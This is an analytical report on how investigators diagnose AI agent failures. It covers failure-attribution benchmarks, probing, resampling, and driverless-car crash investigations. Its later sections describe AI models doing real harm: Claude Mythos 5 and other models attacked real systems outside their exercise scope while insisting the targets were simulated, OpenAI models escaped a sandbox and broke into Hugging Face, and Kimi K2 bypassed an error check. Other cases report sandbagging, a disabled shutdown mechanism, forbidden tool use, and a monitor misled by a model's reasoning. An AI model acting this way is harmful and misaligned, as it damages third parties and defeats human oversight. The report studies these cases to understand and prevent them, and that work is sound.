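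In *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a list of sixteen causes that includes "knowledge limitation", for which they recommend upgrading or augmenting the model. The label doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from false knowledge, and the list has no entry for situations the designers didn't foresee. Like most of the labels in MAST, the taxonomy of multi-agent failures, the other entries mainly describe what went wrong in the run.

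Naming the category also seems harder than finding the step. On Who&When Pro, DeFA chose the right category in 34% to 41% of traces, about half as often as it found the right step. Rough diagnoses can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's output into a system that writes advice for agents based on past runs, accuracy on new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own analysis of failures.

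### Do models know more than they report?

A model might fail to name the right step because it can't find that step, or because it finds it but leaves it out of its answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this on seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). They trained a probe on labeled traces to score each step from the model's internal activity at the end of that step. They took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

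Zheng and colleagues also tried to improve the models' own answers with a technique called grafting, which uses attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier text it draws on. They found heads that tended to focus on the failing step, took the step that most of these heads favored, and strengthened that step's number in the heads that most influence the model's answer.

| Traces | Best prompt for each model | Grafting | Probe |
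|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 11–24% | 22–38% | 37–48% |
| Long | 4–18% | 11–29% | 18–29% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the answer but often fail to output it. But the comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it learned from labeled traces in the same benchmark and the prompted models did not. The probe may have learned patterns such as mistakes being more common near the start or from certain agents. A classifier that saw only each step's position and author would show how much of the probe's accuracy these patterns explain. Grafting is better evidence because it changes the model's own answers, although the researchers also used labeled traces to choose the heads.

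The larger models from OpenAI and Anthropic identify the right step in their answers about as often as probes of the small models do, and outside observers can't probe the larger models.

### Human labels and inserted faults

All these scores assume that each trace has one correct answer and that the annotators found it, but when Bi and colleagues examined AgentScope's errors on Who&When, they found that some traces had several plausible failure points, including where the problem began, where it first became visible and where it settled the outcome. They say Who&When's annotators generally marked the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the error that best explains the result. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope found the marked step in 25.4% of short traces, no more often than the step-by-step prompt.

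That explanation is plausible, though convenient for a method that failed to beat a simple prompt. Duan and colleagues found that agents often fix their own errors, so the first mistake in a trace may be unrelated to the failure. Who&When Pro handles some of the ambiguity by accepting more than one answer for certain traces.

To judge a method for finding the cause, we would need to know how often two people working independently mark the same step. A method that matched one person on 50% of traces would be nearly as good as a second person if the two people agreed on 60%, but poor if they agreed on 95%.

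Inserting faults gives researchers more control over the answer. Bi and colleagues built the 303 traces in AgentErrata by taking runs in which agents had completed a task, inserting a fault that made the task fail, and checking each result by hand. But inserted faults can make a benchmark much easier or much harder. The all-at-once prompt found about 70% of errors in Who&When Pro and at most 4% in AgentErrata. The two tests used different models, which may explain part of the gap. AgentErrata also includes faults with no obvious single location, such as endless repetition. Even when answers within three steps of the labeled error counted as correct, the prompt succeeded only about 20% of the time.

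A more basic problem with AgentErrata is that it lacks the two kinds of failure we want to distinguish. Its traces began as successes, so the agent had the knowledge it needed and could handle the situation. The failures therefore didn't come from a false belief the agent had learned or a situation beyond its design, and a method could score perfectly on the benchmark without being tested on either. The failures in the original Who&When arose naturally, but Bi and colleagues point out that its annotations don't classify them by type.

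### What could the agent have known?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveGeo*, come closer to the question of knowledge. They used map data on six cities to build a simulated world in which restaurants close, traffic builds up and users change their requirements while an agent plans. They tested nine models on 149 tasks in a fixed world and in a changing one. Average success fell from 19.1% to 5.7%, and to 4.0% when the world also contained changes unrelated to the task.

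The simulator records every change and when it took effect. To explain a failure, Zhou and colleagues use these records to separate three things: what the agent observed, what it could have looked up at the time, and what became known only afterwards. This guards against hindsight. Once a customer has complained, an investigator knows that the seller allows 60 days and may be tempted to write that the agent "ignored" the seller's policy. In the refund shop, the separation would work like this:

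| Where the seller's 60-day policy was | What the refusal suggests |
|---|---|
| In the order record that the agent read | The agent had the fact and did not use it |
| In a database that the agent could have searched | The agent did not check |
| In an email that the seller sent after the complaint | The agent had no way to know, so the shop needs to supply the policy |

GPT-5.6 Sol proposes causes from the records, and Claude Opus 5 reviews them and picks the main one. Software checks that every quotation appears in the record it cites. Two people then review each diagnosis independently, and a third settles disagreements. These checks should catch invented evidence, but the human reviewers start from a finished diagnosis, so they may accept a plausible cause that they would not have chosen themselves.

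In the changing world, 79.4% of the failures had the same main cause, which Zhou and colleagues call "change monitoring failure". The agent missed an update it could have looked up and carried on with outdated information. Only about a fifth of the runs included a relevant query after an important change.

Zhou and colleagues also tested three models with the updates supplied directly. Average success was 21.9% in the fixed world, 16.3% when the agents received every necessary update, and 7.2% when they had to find the updates themselves. Supplying the updates recovered about 9 of the 14.7 percentage points lost, which suggests that most of the loss came from not having them. The rest may reflect trouble using them. In more than a third of the runs where an agent saw every necessary change, it reported the changes correctly but still made the wrong decision.

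To pass, an agent had to reproduce each required update word for word, so a paraphrase counted as a failure. Each failed run was also assigned only one main cause, so an agent that missed an update and would have misused it anyway counted only as having missed it.

Change monitoring failures resemble wrong-knowledge failures. For example, the agent believes a restaurant is open because it was open an hour ago, but it has since closed. The agent learned this during the run, not in training, so the fix is to check again before acting. LiveGeo can't produce a novel-situation failure in our sense, because its designers wrote and reviewed every change in advance. We can tell from its records whether information was available to the agent, but the designers' expectations don't vary from case to case.

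### Does the failure come back?

An explanation based on one trace can sound convincing and still be wrong. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by using them to predict new failures. For each failure, a model generates an explanation of what the agent did wrong, at what point, under what condition (the trigger), and what it should have done. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change details such as the subject, the data or the output format.

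For example, an agent might analyze a spreadsheet and stop without saving the report. If it failed because it forgets to deliver files after finishing a calculation, it should make the same mistake on a sibling task, such as querying a database and saving the results in another format. The same agent attempts each sibling, and a model judges whether the error recurs. Huang and colleagues call the error "agent behavior" if it recurs in at least two-thirds of three or more siblings, and "task-specific" if it recurs in none.

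They tested 119 explanations in this way:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Recurred in some siblings, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 |
| Too few siblings to judge | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half predicted an error that never came back. This is a good reason to distrust a diagnosis that rests on a single trace. Those explanations could still be right, since the siblings may have lost some detail that mattered, or the error may be rare.

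The label "agent behavior" can apply to an error the agent usually avoids. A sibling counts as a recurrence if the error appears in any of the three attempts at that task. Suppose an agent makes the error in 30% of attempts. It has about a 66% chance of making it at least once in three attempts, and about a 73% chance of doing so in at least two of three siblings.

The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, builds the tasks, explains the failures and judges whether they recur, so a mistake could go uncaught at all three stages. Huang and colleagues asked two annotators to compare 30 failures with the system's written descriptions of them. The annotators accepted 90% of the matching descriptions and correctly rejected 83% of similar ones that belonged to other failures. They were judging whether a description fit the trace, which is easier than judging whether it gave the right cause. In a manual check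 of 20 tasks, six had either a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format, so an agent could be marked as failing when it had made no mistake.

Recurrence separates persistent errors from one-off errors, but it can't distinguish our two refund failures because both are persistent. An agent that knows only the shop's 30-day policy will keep refusing returns after day 30 to sellers with longer windows. An agent with a false 14-day rule will keep refusing ordinary returns between days 15 and 30.

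Keeping the suspected trigger in every sibling task can hide the real cause. Suppose an agent with a 14-day return rule refuses a marketplace return on day 40, and the investigator blames the seller's separate policy. Every sibling task would then involve a late return to a seller with its own policy. The agent would refuse them all, which would seem to confirm the wrong explanation. The investigator also needs a task without the trigger, such as an ordinary return on day 20. An agent that only has trouble with marketplace returns would pay that refund, but an agent with the 14-day rule would refuse it.

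## What can replaying an incident with altered evidence establish?

An investigator can also edit the trace of the original failure at a chosen point and rerun the model from there. This method, *resampling*, can show whether a piece of evidence affected the agent's action. In the 14-day failure, for example, the investigator could insert the shop's written 30-day policy just before the agent decides. If the agent declines in all 20 replays of the unedited trace and pays in all 20 replays of the edited one, then seeing the policy changes its decision. The original trace could not show this because it records only one version of events.

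### Two diagnoses of the same incidents

Anthropic's security incidents all happened during exercises in which a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's computers. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, covered three of these incidents and diagnosed an operational failure. The company cited the misconfigured internet connection and prompts that set no limits on where to search. It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they reached were simulations.

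Anthropic also found it encouraging that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped on its own after recognizing that its target was real. This was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but the company warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the models. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The September assessment confirmed this biased reasoning and recklessness. It added a fourth incident but covered only the first three in depth.

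The later diagnosis kept the configuration error as a cause and added one that was missing from the first diagnosis. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated.

OpenAI similarly writes about another incident, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it first understood an intrusion by its models mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

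### Four methods and their limits

Anthropic used four methods in its September investigation and listed weaknesses for each:

| Method | What the investigators did | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Read what the model wrote before each action | Models don't always write down everything they are thinking |
| Follow-up questions | Cut the trace off at some point and asked the model about its situation | The wording affects the answers, and the answers may be biased |
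| Interpretability tools | Translated the model's internal activity into words | One tool can invent explanations, and the other only scores single words |
| Resampling | Edited the trace and ran the model again | The edits can't perfectly reproduce the original setting, and earlier misbehavior in the trace may encourage more |

Language models graded most of the results, and people could not check every grade. Anthropic is therefore most confident in comparisons, such as those between edited and unedited traces, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will be that way in both conditions.

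The first two methods depend on the model's account of itself, which earlier sections gave reasons to doubt, while resampling measures what the model does. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This ranking is slightly odd, since the July diagnosis went wrong by taking written reasoning at face value.

The same reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it was given only the instructions, actions and tool results, but only about 1% when it was also given the model's reasoning, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify the actions as permitted. An outside observer can therefore do worse when given more of the trace.

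### What changed Mythos 5's behavior

The investigators first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that its surroundings were real. They showed each tool result from the incident to separate instances of the model, without the preceding context, and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the results to be real. In the original run, Anthropic found only three cases (about 1%) in which the model clearly treated new evidence as real in its reasoning. The model attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

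The comparison probably overstates the bias. The separate instances were answering a direct question, while the original model was working on a task and had less reason to comment. They also hadn't read the prompt saying there was no internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to doubt signs of a real connection. A fairer test would give a fresh instance that prompt before asking the question.

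The follow-up questions are better evidence, because the prompt stayed the same while the answers changed. Shortly after committing to its harmful plan, the model acknowledged in up to about 88% of its answers that its actions could affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 of roughly 1,880, and later almost to zero. It then jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the earlier part of the trace for the second time, so the answers seem to have depended heavily on what was in the model's context.

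The model also defended its course when challenged. When it admitted some chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, the question led it to lower its estimate of the chance that its target was real from 5% to 2% or less.

Anthropic then resampled the run from two points, one before the model had done anything harmful and one just as it was about to commit to its plan. The edits added signs that the surroundings were either real or fake. At the second point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays with signs of reality, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays whichever signs it saw. At the first point, it acted outside the exercise in roughly 74% to 89% of replays, and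 the edits again had no significant effect.

If the model's false belief that it was in a simulation had been the whole cause, weakening that belief should have made the actions less common. A defender of the July diagnosis could reply that the edits changed what the model wrote more than what it believed. When the investigators ended the replays with a question about real-world impact, the model acknowledged any in only 17% of the replays edited to include signs of reality and 10% of the unedited ones, and the margins of error overlapped.

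Stronger evidence did change the model's behavior, so its view of its surroundings mattered. When a tool result included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It seems to have kept going as long as it could still call the target simulated, even when it had just written that the target might be real. A careful agent would have stopped to check, but Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically. This is a good reason to call the model reckless, whether or not it knew the target was real.

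Another experiment reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

The reminder was still in the trace three turns later, so the model still had the information. It had done more work since then, and Anthropic suspects that this momentum also contributed to the biased reasoning. The equivalent in the refund shop would be an agent that reads the 30-day policy, applies it correctly right away, and ignores it a few steps later.

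The interpretability results are weaker. A tool that describes the model's internal activity in words gave some indication of a real environment in 44 (19%) of the 234 places where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated. The tool's descriptions sometimes include made-up details, so Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own.

### Different models, different causes

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognized that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic resampled its run with evidence about reality and evidence about permission:

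| Evidence added | Replays in which the model acted on the real system | Replays in which it did more than read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| An instruction prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The model had a false belief about its authorization, and correcting that belief changed its behavior. This looks much more like a wrong-knowledge failure than Mythos 5's behavior does, although this model formed its belief during the run rather than in training. Anthropic still calls the behavior reckless because the model questioned its authorization in only 1.5% of replays. When investigators asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it had none.

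Resampling also showed that the internal research model's decision to stop after recognizing a real company was unusual. Investigators replayed the run many times from the point where it had stopped, for up to ten further actions each time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have about a 43% probability of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

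A trace records one outcome of a partly random process. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), earlier work on agents identified this randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing incidents. Resampling can't reveal why a particular outcome occurred, but it can estimate how typical that outcome was.

The evidence did influence the internal model. When investigators replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, it never stopped. It always stopped if they began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, compared with 14% of the time after a neutral opening. Allowing the model to withdraw also had a large effect. Its assigned target had shut down partway through the exercise, and the original instructions gave it no way to quit. In replays that let it end an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four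 turns of discovering the shutdown.

The fourth incident points even more clearly to a problem with the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it from stopping. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, though it found that the model never questioned whether it had permission to attack other systems.

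### A new situation and a learned tendency

Both labels fit the Mythos 5 incident, because the untested mixture of signals made the situation new and the model's reckless tendency came from training.

The false belief may have come from training too. Many of Mythos 5's training tasks used simulated websites and applications, so the model was right to conclude "this is a simulation" in those tasks. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, it used that conclusion to justify reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior, mostly in flawed tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. Anthropic suggests that models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. Like the refund agent's 30-day rule, the assumption was true in training but false in a situation nobody had planned for.

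When Anthropic replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time. Most of the eight other models tested held back more than half the time, and two always did. The other models were continuing a history that another model had written, which may have made it easier for them to change course.

The investigators also built new exercises that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 12% to 39% for seven other models. The exercises were simulated, so a model that called them fake was correct, and the percentages may not carry over to real systems. But all eight models faced the same situation, so it is hard to attribute the difference between them to the situation.

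A training experiment gives the most direct evidence that the tendency was learned. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from halfway through one stage of training and continued training it on a broader set of tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries. Some tasks of this kind contain a legitimate obstacle and reward the model only for accepting failure. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released version of Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of that model's training, partly because it worried they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

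That shows how to reduce the tendency, but not where it came from. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that rewards for completing tasks can favor it even if nobody rewards the reasoning itself. Suppose success earns 1 point, a detected violation loses 5, and the monitor catches one violation in ten. Breaking a rule to guarantee success then earns 0.5 points on average (1 − 0.1 × 5), while giving up earns 0, so a model that can rationalize breaking the rule will score better on average than one that gives up.

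Anthropic's records give this explanation little direct support. Milder forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on to 2.0% near the end, whereas rewarding such reasoning should have made it more common. But the classifier that found these cases used only the model's written reasoning, so it would have missed any bias the model did not write down.

### Checks from outside the company

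Anthropic built the model, ran the exercises and made both diagnoses, so independent confirmation would be valuable. In September it announced an agreement for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four incidents with wide access to traces and staff. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026, though it has published other reviews of Anthropic's work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a report Anthropic wrote in August, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was about the speed of AI research.

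The nearest outside evidence comes from a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so this sort of behavior doesn't require an accidental connection.

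Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated AISI's test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often used invalid justifications to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This mismatch between stated knowledge and action is clearer than in most of Anthropic's replays. Other companies' models gave similar results, but the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

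### From hypothesis to test

Some researchers call this kind of work *model forensics*, the investigation of why a model took a concerning action. *Model Incrimination* practices it in six test environments. The protocol has two stages, and the second usually involves a prediction:

1. Read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses about the cause. The reasoning may be unfaithful, but it suggests explanations that an investigator would not have thought of.
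2. Work out what each hypothesis predicts, change the prompt or environment accordingly, and run the model again.

Nobody has a record of the true cause to check the answer against, so the researchers look for agreement between experiments with different weaknesses.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a companion post, uses the protocol to separate mistakes from misalignment. A bad action is a *mistake* if the system didn't realize it was causing harm, and *misalignment* if it knowingly violated the user's intent. This distinction is different from the one between novel-situation and wrong-knowledge failures. Both refund refusals are mistakes, because in each case the agent thinks it is applying the right policy. The protocol could separate them from the day-45 refund, which the agent paid even though it knew the rule.

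In one case study, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, was asked to add an automatic error check to a software library and then save the change. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. The model could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and it often remarked in its reasoning on how much work the fixes would be.

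The researchers compared three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids effort | With fewer errors to fix, it will use the workaround less | It did |
| The model mistakenly thinks it shouldn't fix the errors | Asked about the situation in the third person, it will sometimes advise against fixing them | It never did |
| The model knows the developer would disapprove | After a workaround, it will more often choose a narrow review that would miss what it did | It did not |

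The researchers concluded that the laziness was real, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. In our terms this is a disposition failure, since neither adding a fact nor correcting one would remove the tendency. It may still not be misalignment, because the model may not have realized that the developer would object. The two results supporting laziness are fairly convincing. The last result is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge, because the model may have found the choice of review confusing, suspected a test, or been unwilling to hide its work even though it knew the work was wrong.

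### When a benign explanation is not harmless

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behavior turned out to have a benign explanation. The table gives five of them, with the closest label from the terms used here:

| Behavior | Explanation found | Closest label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results in place of defamatory ones about Anthropic | It took the planted results for an attack, which training had taught it to ignore | Wrong knowledge |
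| DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a math test | It read a document about the consequences of high scores as an instruction to underperform | Wrong knowledge |
| Gemini 3 Pro used a forbidden tool | The permitted tool was broken, and the instructions did not cover that | Novel situation |
| Models solving math problems disabled a shutdown mechanism | They were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority | Novel situation, if nobody had foreseen the conflict |
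| Claude Mythos Preview used overly aggressive methods to finish tasks | Its drive to complete the user's goals outweighed the risks | Disposition |

Clearer instructions eliminated the behavior in the third and fourth cases, which is good evidence that a gap in the instructions contributed. The cases show that investigators shouldn't infer bad intent from a bad action, but they were chosen for the post to make that point, so they don't show how often the benign explanation is right.

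The label "benign" is also too broad. The last case is on the list because the model was trying to help its user, but Anthropic cites reckless actions by the same model as an earlier and milder form of what went wrong in its security incidents. Investigators who stopped after ruling out malice would have cleared the model and left the problem unfixed.

Mythos 5's behavior is hard to classify as either a mistake or misalignment. It often wrote that its surroundings were simulated, which suggests a mistake, but it reached that conclusion by dismissing evidence that separate instances could read correctly. A definition based on what a system knew is hard to apply when the system's reasoning is biased against finding out. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

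### Can behavior reveal a motive?

The main objection to all of this is that behavior is not enough to identify motive, because many different motives can produce the same action, including some that a human investigator would never consider. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats this as the core difficulty of model forensics, and adds that a model may have no single motive to find. One part of its internal activity might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it.

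Resampling narrows down the motive only if the possible motives predict different results. In another of the ten cases, Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to improve a general prompt for solving math problems, but it often wrote the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. The model stopped when the software made it note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post attributes the original behavior to poor judgment, but a model that had been cheating knowingly might also stop once it had to report on itself, so the experiment does not settle which explanation is right.

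Aditya and Gerson studied a model, Kimi K2.5, that had to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client was using its product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model disclosed concerns to the investors in 65% of runs. When harmless text replaced the surveillance material, the model never disclosed concerns, which confirmed that the material had triggered the disclosures.

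Removing the ethical content from the material reduced disclosure to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single edit, although the model cited another reason more often. Disclosure fell to about 3% only when Aditya and Gerson removed several factors together. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but reduced disclosure from 18% to 13% once other factors had been removed. An edit that has no effect may therefore have removed a real cause while another cause was still strong enough to produce the action.

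This matters for the Mythos 5 replays, where the most striking result is that one edit did not change the model's actions. Taken alone, that result could mean that the model's belief was irrelevant, that the edit was too weak to change the belief, or that momentum from earlier actions hid the effect. An outright statement did stop the original route, which rules out the first explanation. The scope reminder's effect faded, which supports the third but doesn't exclude the second. The evidence for recklessness comes from these results together and doesn't depend on choosing one motive.

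Motive matters less for telling our two kinds of failure apart. An investigator mainly needs to know which information would have changed the decision, and resampling can measure that directly. In the refund shop, the replays might look like this:

| Text added before the decision | Marketplace order, day 40 | Ordinary order, day 20; agent has learned 14 days | Ordinary order, day 45; agent closes tickets regardless |
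|---|---|---|---|
| None | Declines | Declines | Pays |
| The shop's 30-day policy | Declines | Pays | Pays |
| The seller's 60-day policy | Pays | Not relevant | Not relevant |

The three failures respond differently to the edits, even though the first two begin with the same refusal. But the edits can't distinguish false knowledge from missing knowledge. Adding the 30-day policy corrects an agent that has a false rule, and adding the gift-card policy would also correct an agent that had no rule about gift cards. Replays also can't show whether the designers foresaw marketplace orders.

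The day-45 column needs an extra check, since the agent might have paid only because it overlooked the added policy. The investigator could add, in the same place as the policy, a direct instruction not to refund this order. If the agent obeys, it reads text there, and its failure to follow the policy needs another explanation. If it still pays, the policy edit may not have tested its knowledge.

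## What do accident investigations and incident reports record?

Accident investigators can ask an agent's designers whether they had foreseen a situation, which replays can't show. Driverless cars have a longer public record of such investigations than language-model agents do, so their accidents are a good test of the labels "novel situation" and "wrong knowledge". For each case below, we ask whether the situation was within the system's intended scope, whether the company had tested for it, what the system wrongly predicted or assumed, and what changed afterwards.

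### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The location was clearly one the car was meant to handle. According to the NTSB, the road was dry and lit, and the car was on its second loop of the route with an operator in the driver's seat.

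The car's radar detected the woman about 5.6 seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). The software first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that the software treated her as stationary whenever it classified her as an unknown object. It also treated her as a new object after every change, so it lost the record of where she had been and couldn't determine that she was crossing. With about a second left, it detected that a collision was coming, but a feature meant to prevent needless hard braking held back the brakes.

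The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Streetsblog USA, 2019), so the designers had presumably not tested for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber later changed the software extensively.

Under our definition this is a novel-situation failure, because the definition depends on what the designers anticipated, not what they should have anticipated. The omission is well established because the NTSB could examine Uber's design. But "novel" is an odd word for something pedestrians do every day, and the label should not excuse the designers.

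The software's second fault was that it discarded an object's history. This could cause trouble with anything the software had difficulty classifying, including a pedestrian in a crosswalk, so the fault could occur in situations the car was clearly meant to handle. It resembles wrong knowledge, except that engineers had programmed the false assumption and the car had not learned it.

The NTSB instead gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and supervision among the contributing factors. A database that stored only the probable cause would list the crash under human error.

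### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause.

News reports of Exponent's findings seem to conflict because they cover different moments. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the car accurately detected and tracked the pedestrian before hitting her, while Electrek (2024) reports that it never classified or tracked her afterward. After the impact, most of her body was out of view of the car's lidar, a laser sensor, according to Carrier Management (2024). Her feet and lower legs remained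 visible to a side camera, but the software detected them only briefly.

The software also classified the frontal impact as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled the software in November 2023 because, according to NHTSA (the US road safety regulator), it could cause a car to do this after a collision.

Collisions were within the intended scope, since the car had a subsystem for detecting them and more than one programmed response. But Cruise may not have planned for a person trapped under a car whose sensors had lost track of her. The false classification was also a judgment about one event rather than a false rule learned in advance. We should call this wrong knowledge if the software often mistook frontal impacts for side impacts, but the unusual situation explains more if it made the mistake only because a person was thrown in from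 the next lane. We lean weakly toward a novel-situation failure.

Koopman (2024), an analysis of the crash based on the published reports, describes the outside review as 109 pages from Quinn Emanuel, largely about "who knew what, and who said what to whom, when", and 86 redacted pages on the technical cause. Commenting on the version Cruise first released, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions (Smith, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), the investigators could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistants saw that evening.

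### Three Waymo cases

In December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backward at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo explained in February 2024 that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. The company had updated its cars by mid-January and then filed a recall.

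Tow trucks are ordinary traffic, so the road scene was in scope, but this way of towing was unusual. The faulty prediction works for nearly every vehicle on the road and fails for one that the designers probably didn't have in mind, much like the refund agent's 30-day rule. We have moderate confidence that this was a novel-situation failure. The second crash shows that the error could recur, but a false rule about towed vehicles in general would also have produced a second crash. It would help to know whether Waymo had tested vehicles towed at an angle.

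The school bus recall, by contrast, involved a situation that Waymo had foreseen. US drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and Waymo had designed its cars to do so. In the fall of 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, and the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes by late November. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall in December. The Austin district reported several more violations after the update.

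This was clearly a failure within the intended scope, but it is harder to establish whether it was a wrong-knowledge failure. The cars may have failed to detect the lights, or detected them and applied a wrong rule about when it was safe to go. The violations after the update suggest that Waymo's first diagnosis was incomplete or that there was more than one cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings on a January 2026 case, the car stopped and queried a human remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on based on that false information.

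On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections. Waymo then suspended its service. Three days later it explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm their choice, and so many asked at once that the answers came late and the cars waited. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

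Each car was therefore in a situation its designers had foreseen, and its knowledge of the traffic rules was correct. But Waymo had apparently not planned for hundreds of cars needing help in the same hour. This is a novel-situation failure of the fleet, which an investigator examining one car's records would probably miss. The classification is fairly firm, though it rests on Waymo's own account.

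### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the most important 2026 case for this report. In July, OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, broke out of an isolated test environment. They found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

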